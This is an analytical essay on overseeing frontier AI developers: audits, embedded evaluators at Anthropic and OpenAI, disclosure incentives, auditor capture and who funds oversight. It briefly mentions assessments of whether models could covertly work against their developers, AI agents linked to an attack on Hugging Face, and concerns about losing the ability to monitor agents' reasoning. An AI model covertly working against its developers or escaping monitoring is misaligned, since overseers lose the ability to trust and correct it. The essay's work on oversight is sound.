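Outsiders had relied on the old promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. It concedes that readers could easily think the company had bound itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the company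 for giving up firm commitments but preferred an open change to a quiet one just before a release.

If auditors had checked Anthropic's compliance in January 2026 and again in March and found no violations, both reports could have been accurate, even though the company had dropped its most important promise in between. Such an audit can establish that a developer followed the rules in force on a certain date, but it can't guarantee that those rules will still apply when they become expensive to follow.

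Auditors could do more if they also examined the change, including who proposed it, what evidence the board saw and whether a model was about to cross the old threshold. That would help outsiders tell a sensible revision from a convenient one. It would not have given Anthropic a reason to pause alone, because its stated problem was what its competitors would do. A rule that binds Anthropic and its competitors could solve that problem.

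### Making an audit harder to satisfy on paper

Bank regulators responded to the biased models by restricting them rather than abolishing them. The later Basel III rules limit how far a bank's models can reduce its capital requirement below the level set by the standard approach. Supervisors also increased their inspections. In 2017, the European Central Bank began a review of internal models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff.

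An AI regulator could set a similar floor by requiring certain safeguards for every model above a given size, whatever the developer's own tests show. Larkfield would then gain less from reclassifying six borderline answers. Some harmless models would carry unnecessary safeguards, but even a modest floor can rule out the worst practices.

The regulator could base the minimum on commitments companies have already made. A company that adopted the strongest commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, according to Stelling and colleagues. Some of the strongest commitments come from companies that don't build the most capable models and may never have to honor them, so the regulator would need to check that each one is workable for frontier developers.

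Checking results alongside processes would expose some of the paperwork that Power worried about. Suppose Larkfield predicts that one attack in 1,000 will get past its safeguards. After release, outside testers try 1,000 attacks and 20 succeed. The auditors can then ask whether attackers have improved or the original test was too easy. If Larkfield's predictions are always too optimistic, especially near a threshold, the regulator can stop accepting them. These comparisons would show how far to trust the company's estimates, though they wouldn't measure the risk of a catastrophe.

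Developers could also check themselves more seriously by setting up an internal audit function, which examines a company's controls and reports to its board rather than to the managers it examines. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) suggest in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that it cover the model, the systems around it and the way the company makes decisions. Audits of decision-making cost the least and stay valid the longest. Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce experts and go out of date quickly as attackers find new methods.

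Internal auditors can act faster than outside auditors because they are already inside the company. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual outside audit could arrive three releases late. An internal team could look at Larkfield's weekly reviews in any month and ask a reviewer what she had read. The EU's Code of Practice already requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for assuring the board that their risk management is adequate, though it doesn't require that to be an internal audit department.

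The team would still work for Larkfield, and its independence would depend on a board that may care more about the next release. Anthropic moved some of this oversight outside its board in April 2026, when it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, request external reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers it selects.

If the internal auditors report in March that reviewers are signing a template, and a researcher misuses the unfiltered model in June, the directors can't say that nobody told them. Directors who foresee this have a reason to act in April, but also a reason to prefer vague reports. A public overseer should therefore be able to read the original reports and speak to the head of internal audit without managers in the room. The overseer could also repeat a few of the internal team's checks. If the notes record that a reviewer studied a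 week's activity, but system logs show that she opened the file for five minutes, the overseer has reason to doubt both Larkfield's reviews and its auditors' work.

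## What an overseer can learn from a firm that knows more

The reviewer at Larkfield knows that she spent five minutes on a file before signing it off, and the engineers who trained the next model have seen it give answers that nobody outside the company has read. An overseer would like to know both things, but needs different methods to find out what people did and what a model can do.

### Hidden facts and hidden conduct

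Someone selling a used car may know that its engine is about to fail, which economists call hidden information. A driver with generous insurance may stop locking the car at night, which is a hidden action because the insurer can't see it. At an AI developer, hidden information includes what a model can do and how often its safeguards fail. Hidden actions include staff skipping tests and managers ignoring warnings.

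Testing works well for uncovering hidden facts about a model. Testers with access to Larkfield's model can check for themselves whether it would help a novice with dangerous biology, and they may discover something Larkfield doesn't know. But testing reveals little about the firm's conduct, because the model could pass even if Larkfield had skipped its own safety tests and been lucky. Auditors can examine conduct and show, for example, that three former researchers kept their access to the unfiltered model, but they can't show how dangerous that model is.

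The division isn't perfect, because testing can also reveal how a firm behaves, as when testers find that a filter is weaker than the one they approved. Auditors, in turn, may find a training run that nobody can explain, a sign that another model may exist. Testers need to know that before they can ask for the model.

So a trustee copes better with hidden facts about models that it knows of, and an orchestrator that audits copes better with hidden conduct. But the orchestrator depends more on the developer's honesty. A tester who doubts Larkfield's score can run the test again, while an auditor who doubts its account of last month's meeting can check only the minutes, the system logs and people's memories, and Larkfield controls her access to all of them.

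### When firms volunteer what they know

*Seeking Truth for Power* (2004), by Cary Coglianese, Richard Zeckhauser and Edward Parson, is about how regulators get information from the firms they regulate. Firms often know the most about their own risks but have little reason to share bad news that could bring stricter rules.

Developers sometimes share what they know voluntarily. Suppose five developers each know how many attacks in 1,000 get past their safeguards, and the figures are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. They can stay silent but can't lie, because outsiders can check any figure they publish. Customers assume that a silent developer is average, so they expect a figure of 4. The developers with 1, 2 and 3 look better if they publish. The average of the remaining two is 7, so the developer with 4 publishes as well. Only the worst developer is then silent, and everyone can guess that its figure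 is bad.

This works only if customers care about the figure, know that it exists and can't think of a respectable reason for silence. Frontier AI developers often have such a reason. On 5 November 2026, METR published an analysis of internal data from Anthropic. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that revealing what drove the speedup would show other companies how to go faster. He may well be right, but readers can't tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company.

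Voluntary disclosure also fails when what a developer discloses would trigger a penalty. If the law stops only developers that report a high failure rate, a developer with a high rate does better by staying quiet and accepting the suspicion. An overseer can change this by treating silence like a bad result and by fining developers less for lapses they report themselves.

Developers have less excuse for secrecy when they can show the evidence to a few outsiders in confidence. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of Anthropic's finding about the chemical and biological risks of its model Mythos 5.1, notes that the finding rests largely on subjective evidence. The review calls for a third party to see all the non-public data behind the finding, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion.

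METR has worked in roughly this way. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's claims relied substantially on non-public evidence, including a survey of how its staff use its models. The reviewers had seen some of that evidence, but they didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

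Reviews like these can catch weak reasoning and claims that the documents contradict. They are less likely to catch omissions, because the reviewers mostly see what the developer gives them.

### What an inspection has to find

How much that matters depends on the penalty. Suppose Larkfield saves $10 million by skipping a safeguard and pays $50 million if auditors find out. If auditors examine a share *a* of cases and have a chance *d* of finding the lapse in a case they examine, a self-interested Larkfield skips the safeguard whenever

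10 > *a* × *d* × 50

Auditors with good access find the lapse 80 percent of the time. If they examine a quarter of cases, the expected penalty is $10 million and Larkfield gains nothing on average by skipping. If they examine more than a quarter, it loses money on average by skipping.

Auditors who see only what Larkfield hands over find the lapse 20 percent of the time. Even if the overseer pays for four times as many audits, so that every case is examined, the expected penalty is only $10 million, which leaves Larkfield indifferent between committing the lapse and avoiding it.

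A higher penalty can make up for poor access, up to a point. With a 20 percent chance of detection and audits of a quarter of cases, the fine would have to exceed $200 million. If auditors with good access examined every case, a fine above $12.5 million would be enough. Better access helps little where the law caps fines as low as Illinois does.

The calculation treats the chance of detection as fixed, but a developer that knows where the auditors won't look can take its shortcuts there. This is a reason for auditors to choose their own samples and make some unannounced visits.

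Auditors also need time to use their access. METR's investigators at first had two days to examine the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigation lasted six days only because OpenAI invited them back twice. With so little time, an auditor can miss important evidence even with a copy of every log.

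### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer, could considerably improve the chance of detection. They can read records that nobody selected for them and notice when a team stops holding its weekly review. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to bring them into his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same on 12 September.

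Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. According to CNBC (2026), Anthropic acknowledged at the time that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR goes further. On 15 October, it announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, as CNA reported in *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The fullest account is Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's staff may share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

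METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them and can require redactions only in narrow categories that it defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

This freedom matters because a published report is the only penalty an evaluator of this kind can impose. Suppose an unfavorable report would cost Larkfield $50 million in lost customers, but Larkfield can block half of these reports. The expected loss from each unfavorable finding is then $25 million, which has the same effect as halving a fine.

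METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can also publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish them.

Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. METR has similar access but lacks an examiner's authority. Bank examiners work for an agency that can punish the bank, and the bank can't make them leave, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

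### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
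| METR | Harmful or unintended behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model from that run, and records of what it did and which behavior the monitors flagged |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after training | Six weeks with selected models, the tests and their results; a second assessment planned for early 2027 |
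| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers inside OpenAI, using Goodfire's own software |

The assessors have freedom in some respects. METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Transluce, by contrast, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will publish some findings but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks its role looks more like contract work.

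Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

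Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Some rule like this makes sense. Larkfield's auditors checked a reviewer's story against the staffing records before relying on it. But they took the records they needed, whereas Apollo may have to ask the company it is investigating. Apollo's best protection is that it can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

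The assessments' narrow scope seems more important than the lack of Slack access. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. They are looking for hidden facts about models and tests, and may find important ones, but nobody is responsible for noticing if a manager overrules the safety staff.

### How much access is enough

In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed an open letter on the conditions for this work. Jefferson Public Radio reported that they want several groups of evaluators at each company, all with the same access as the company's own safety staff. The evaluators should keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that evaluators also demand that nobody assess a lab they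 have other significant business with.

METR's access to Anthropic nearly meets these conditions, but METR is the only group with such access. SecureBio lacks editorial control because it needs permission to publish. Accenture has a large commercial relationship with Anthropic. When the two companies expanded their partnership, Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. OpenAI's assessors have less access than its safety staff.

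The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published AEF-1, a more modest, voluntary checklist of minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that AEF-1 covers access to AI systems, data and documentation, but not to the development process, the underlying code or the people who build the systems.

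An evaluator could therefore meet AEF-1 without speaking to any engineers. That may be acceptable when testing whether a model can write malware, but it isn't enough to find out why staff ignored a warning. According to Mother Jones, METR said in October that experiments on unreleased models would ideally need access to code and infrastructure similar to that of an employee studying the same questions.

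An evaluator with editorial control need not publish everything. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guide, advises evaluators to report uncertainty and limitations but withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil a test. The evaluator should decide what to withhold, since a developer could describe almost any embarrassing detail as dangerous.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

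Staff are often the quickest source of information about hidden conduct, so it matters what happens to those who talk. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) names them as Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

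Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In posts quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed he was actually fired for repeatedly warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

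OpenAI gave a different account on 9 October, which Financial Express quotes in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said a thorough investigation had found that all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what they described in their open letter. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns and said it had never fired anyone for that. It also said it generally keeps employment matters private.

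The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation, and the former employees can't prove what its managers were thinking. Korbak and Balesni also worried that OpenAI would use the firings to pull back from METR. METR is one of the four assessors, but its first assessment is narrower than the one it had proposed.

The firings can discourage other employees from speaking openly to assessors, whichever account is true. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell what is safe to say, so the easiest course is to say very little. CNBC reported Balesni's claim that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. A developer can reduce this uncertainty by telling staff in writing what they may share, as Anthropic did with its short list of exceptions. A legal right to speak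 to the overseer would be more reliable, because the developer couldn't withdraw it.

### When the developer doesn't know either

Even candid staff can only explain what they understand. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to link its own agents to it, so an overseer who interviewed everyone at the company on the fifth day would probably have learned nothing about the attack.

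This problem may grow as AI does more of the building of AI. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each say AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. In open-source AI projects, they found output had risen while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. This is indirect evidence about frontier developers, because outsiders can't count their internal reviews.

A proposed "comprehension audit" would test whether people at a company still understand what they are building. An independent auditor, preferably one embedded in the company, picks an important piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains a model. The people responsible then explain it in a meeting, without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. They need a thorough grasp of the design and how it works in practice, and good familiarity with the results. They don't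 have to explain why the model behaves as it does internally, because nobody in the field can do that well.

If they fail, they must stop developing that piece of work, and any release that depends on it, until they can explain it. A team that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything. At Larkfield, an auditor might ask the product team why the filter blocks one kind of question and allows another. If the team can only answer that an AI agent wrote the filter and the tests passed, the auditor learns that the team can't explain the filter's behavior, which neither a refusal rate nor a signed approval form would reveal.

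The proposal needs testing, because staff might rehearse for the meeting, and a team could understand its work perfectly and still build something dangerous. But it shows that an overseer can't assume the developer has the answers and is hiding them.

### What California's experts recommended

California may soon give overseers stronger rights to information. In September, Governor Newsom convened four experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who helped devise both regulatory markets and comprehension audits.

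The recommendations that Newsom released on 18 November would have the state set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment, as Random Lengths News reported in *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They would also let state officials order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency.

Several of the recommendations in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* deal with what developers know and outsiders don't:

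- Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.
- They would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.
- Protections for whistleblowers would extend to contractors and former employees.
- The state would license auditors and could revoke the license of one that lacked independence or expertise.

The computing figure is useful because auditors can compare it with a developer's hardware and electricity records. The reporting deadline is weaker on its own, because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed and may be tempted to decide that an incident it has noticed wasn't critical. An auditor who can read the internal incident log would see both the incident and the developer's decision about whether it was critical.

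None of this is law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Getting too close

Evaluators who share an office with Larkfield's staff may start to see things as the staff do. They eat lunch with the people they assess, admire their work and perhaps hope to join them. Regulators say overseers are captured when they come to serve the firms they are supposed to watch. This can happen to an embedded evaluator without a bribe or threat, if she gives her friends at the firm the benefit of the doubt.

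Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, CalMatters reported. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in.

Yet familiarity also makes embedding useful. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, thinks employees would stop talking in a developer's Slack channel if intelligence officials joined it. Evaluators know the culture and can tell a joke from a warning. Leicht therefore wants independent organizations to embed with developers and report to the government, which would decide how to respond.

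Leicht accepts that evaluators' familiarity with developers makes them less adversarial, but he thinks this is a much bigger problem while developers choose whether to let them in. If the government required access, evaluators could annoy a developer without fear of losing it. They would still have friends at the company, so Leicht also suggests rotating evaluators and building up more organizations that can do the work.

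Rotating evaluators means they spend more of their time learning how the company works. If an evaluator needs three months to learn this at Larkfield and leaves after a year, that is a quarter of her time there. Staggering the changes would help, so that someone who knows the company always works beside someone who has just arrived. California's new law on auditors addresses another route to capture. It bars an audit firm from assigning anyone who held material responsibility at the developer for the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

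METR's November report on Anthropic is mildly encouraging, because METR had close access to internal data and staff and still published the awkward finding that Anthropic was speeding up while its chief executive called for the industry to slow down. But Anthropic says that work was separate from the embedded evaluators, and McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions. A harder test will come when an embedded team finds something Anthropic disputes shortly before an important release.

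An overseer can check its embedded evaluators by giving a sample of the records they reviewed to a second team that has never worked at the developer, and by asking outside testers to attack the safeguards the evaluators found adequate. If these newcomers keep finding serious problems that the embedded evaluators missed or excused, the overseer should replace the embedded evaluators.

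## Who chooses and pays the overseer

An overseer can replace embedded evaluators who have grown too close to Larkfield. But if Larkfield hires the evaluators itself, it can replace them too, and it has the most reason to do so when they find too many problems. A testing firm that wants its contract renewed can stop attacking a safeguard after three days instead of ten, and an audit firm in the same position can accept a five-minute review as sufficient.

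### Verifiers with customers to please

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives since July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot program in which a state department may approve up to five verifiers. According to the AI Frontiers essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers under plans like these. A verifier with high standards could then lose customers to one with lower standards.

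In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl compares the verifiers with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans together and paid the agencies to grade the bundles. If an agency's analyst thought a bundle didn't deserve AAA, the safest grade, the bank went to a more compliant agency. The government certified the agencies, but Scholl thinks being strict made no business sense for them. The penalties for bad ratings were about a decade away and too small to threaten an agency's survival, while a strict agency would have lost customers immediately.

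There is some evidence that credit rating agencies' ratings depended on who paid. A 2011 study by Strobl and Xia compared the grades that the same companies received from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The grades differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

A verifier of frontier AI would have very few customers. If five developers each provided an equal share of its income, losing one would cut that income by a fifth.

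### License, reputation and liability

Supporters of letting verifiers compete reply that a lenient verifier has a lot to lose. The nonprofit Fathom, which promotes the idea, says in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that developers would volunteer for checks to earn "a trusted signal" and legal clarity. A certificate from a verifier known for passing everyone would be a weak signal. The government could also revoke that verifier's license, and victims could sue it if the law made verifiers liable for negligence.

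A professional body could also discipline its members. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, recommends public registers of members, a complaints process, peer review and published disciplinary decisions. It also suggests requiring members to carry insurance against claims over bad work, once insurers offer suitable policies.

Scholl doubts that such threats are strong enough. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, were fined only $745,000. Arthur Andersen did lose its customers after the energy company Enron failed, but governments have since avoided closing large accounting firms because so few remain. He also thinks some buyers of AI would prefer a lenient verifier, because they bear only a small part of the risk and may just want more features. People who buy a building, by contrast, want a strict fire inspector because their own property could burn.

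Delay weakens the threats further. Suppose a lenient verifier earns an extra $10 million a year for ten years, but has a one in five chance of contributing to a disaster that costs it a business worth $300 million. It gains $100 million and expects to lose $60 million, so it is financially better off being lenient.

AI Frontiers proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates Larkfield's risks has to pay for the damage itself, so it has a reason to send in strict assessors. This should work well for moderate harms, but an insurer can't lose more than its capital. If it has $2 billion, a $200 billion catastrophe costs it no more than a $2 billion accident, and it has no financial reason to care about the difference. Larkfield would also choose its insurer, and might choose one that asks few questions.

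### The experiment in Gujarat

From 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat required the most polluting factories to hire an outside environmental auditor every year. The auditors visited three times, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. They had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for an inaccurate report. An audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row.

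The rules worked badly. Plants reported paying about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around two cities and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

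1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges never audited this class of plant themselves, so they weren't competing for the same customers.
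4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated some of those auditors' readings as well, without warning them.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
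|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings that the repeat checks put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" here means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. Auditors hired by the plants reported that only 7 percent of soot and dust readings were over the limit, but repeat checks found that 59 percent were. The assigned auditors were much more honest, though not completely.

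Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more violations at the plants it had been assigned than at the plants that had hired it. Better auditors therefore didn't explain the difference.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at both groups of plants. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and most came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also made the average reduction larger. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

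The dirtiest plants had good reason to react, because the regulator punished them most severely. It had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. More honest audits would probably have achieved less if nobody had acted on them.

Duflo and colleagues can't say which of the four changes mattered most, because they introduced all four together. The bonus for accuracy probably helped, since reported pollution jumped just as the bonus began. But every assigned auditor became eligible at the same time, leaving no comparison group for the bonus alone. The researchers also raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the polluters pay into the pool and can argue about its size.

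### Copying Gujarat with five developers

Gujarat had between 34 and 42 audit firms during the experiment. Frontier AI has about five developers and very few firms that can audit them. Suppose there are four such firms, and two can't work on Larkfield because of other business. A lottery would choose between the remaining two, and each could expect to audit Larkfield again soon, so it would do little to stop auditor and developer from becoming familiar with each other. It would still prevent Larkfield from dropping a firm for writing a harsh report, but a public body could achieve that without a lottery by assigning the auditors itself.

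Repeat checks would be the most useful feature to copy. With five audits a year, checking a fifth of them would mean checking only one, so it would be better to repeat a fifth of the findings in every audit. A second team that repeated ten randomly chosen findings out of 50 would have about a 50 percent chance of catching at least one false finding if three were false, and a 92 percent chance if ten were. A government institute or a university that didn't also sell audits could do this. It would need the same version of the model and would have to work quickly, before the product changed.

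This works for findings that a second team can measure again, such as how often a safeguard fails or how many accounts can open the unfiltered model. It works less well for judgments, because two honest auditors may disagree about whether Larkfield's board took a warning seriously.

Bonuses for accuracy are riskier. Scholl objects to assigning verifiers at random because it removes the competition that is supposed to make them invent better tests. Gujarat's bonus restored a kind of competition, but it rewarded auditors for getting the same answer as the colleges. That makes sense for measuring smoke, but an AI tester might earn such a bonus by trying only the attacks that the second team was likely to try. Paying testers extra for finding a serious new flaw, once the second team had reproduced it, would encourage them to be more inventive.

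The fee would have to vary with the work. A model that runs its own code takes longer to examine than a chatbot, and a flat fee for both would tempt an audit firm to rush the harder job. The public body could set the fee for each type of audit before anyone knew the result.

### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, directly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. Spread evenly, that would be at least $200 million a year from each, or 20 times what CAISI, the American government's testing center, receives. This is an expected investment, not Accenture's fee, which the announcement doesn't give.

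Accenture brings expertise to the evaluation. In January 2026, it announced that it would buy Faculty, a British AI firm with more than 400 specialists, according to eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026). Faculty, which leads the evaluation, already worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on safety.

Accenture's other work with Anthropic complicates its role as an evaluator. Since December 2025, the two companies have run a joint group that helps businesses adopt Claude. In their open letter of September 2026, the evaluators opposed such ties and ruled out any payment that depends on the findings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

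A flat fee would satisfy the rule about payment but not the rule about other business. Suppose a consultancy makes $10 million in profit from evaluating a developer and $100 million from selling services built on that developer's models. The consultancy then has more to lose from a damaging report than the evaluation is worth, however it is paid. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was in a similar position. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that the firm earned millions from consulting for Enron and ignored signs of fraud.

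Nobody has shown that Accenture has softened a finding. Its agreement with Anthropic isn't exclusive, so Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators. Anthropic also says that in the long run funding for oversight should come from "pooled or government sources", which suggests it sees the problem too.

### METR and its donors

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, takes no payment from developers for assessing their risks, so OpenAI didn't pay for that investigation. METR says on its website that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models ("significant free tokens"). It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers.

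METR's money comes mainly from donors, including the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The UK AI Security Institute has also contributed, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical assistance. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports that METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months in 2026. Protos doubles this to get an annual figure, but commitments can cover several years, so the doubled figure doesn't show how much METR spends.

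The nonprofit AVERI, which former OpenAI policy chief Miles Brundage founded to promote frontier AI audits, accepts donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, as long as they aren't executives. Brundage described these donors to Fortune (2026) as "people who know where the bodies are buried". They may well want stricter oversight than their employers do, but they may also own shares that would lose value after an unfavorable audit.

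Donors can also have conflicts of interest. In September 2026, the writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR ultimately depends on money tied to Anthropic's shares. He said that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps fund foundations that support METR. Protos reported the allegation without checking it. Moskovitz has said that his foundation holds all the shares and that he doesn't personally benefit from them. METR's list of supporters doesn't name the foundations Bass mentioned, but the list is incomplete and includes funds that pool many people's donations. Even if Bass were right, the link would be much less direct than a fee from Anthropic. METR could largely settle the matter by publishing how much each large donor gives and which AI shares that donor holds.

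In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's checklist, for letting an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He adds that its employment check misses recent jobs and pending job offers. An evaluator could therefore pass that check while a developer was offering her a job at four times her salary.

Friendship can also bias an evaluator who takes no money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules for accountants, who can't audit people they have lived with or dated. Such a rule would be hard to apply in a field this small, but an evaluator could at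 least keep staff with close ties to a developer off assessments of that developer.

METR refuses payment, but it still needs a developer's permission to carry out an assessment. It assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide. A developer that dislikes a report can decline the next assessment or stop providing free tokens.

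### Who else could pay

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million at 2025 spending levels, comparable to what large American companies pay their auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, rotate assessors between companies and give the assessors a protected way to report interference.

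Under this plan, Larkfield couldn't punish an assessor by taking its money elsewhere. But the developers could still agree to contribute less, or press the fund to accept only undemanding assessors. A law that fixed the contributions and had a public body choose the assessors would prevent both.

Taxpayers could pay instead. A government laboratory has no customers to please, which is one of the trustee model's main advantages, but ministers can cut its budget after an inconvenient report. A compulsory fee on developers would help protect the budget if the legislature set the fee for several years at a time.

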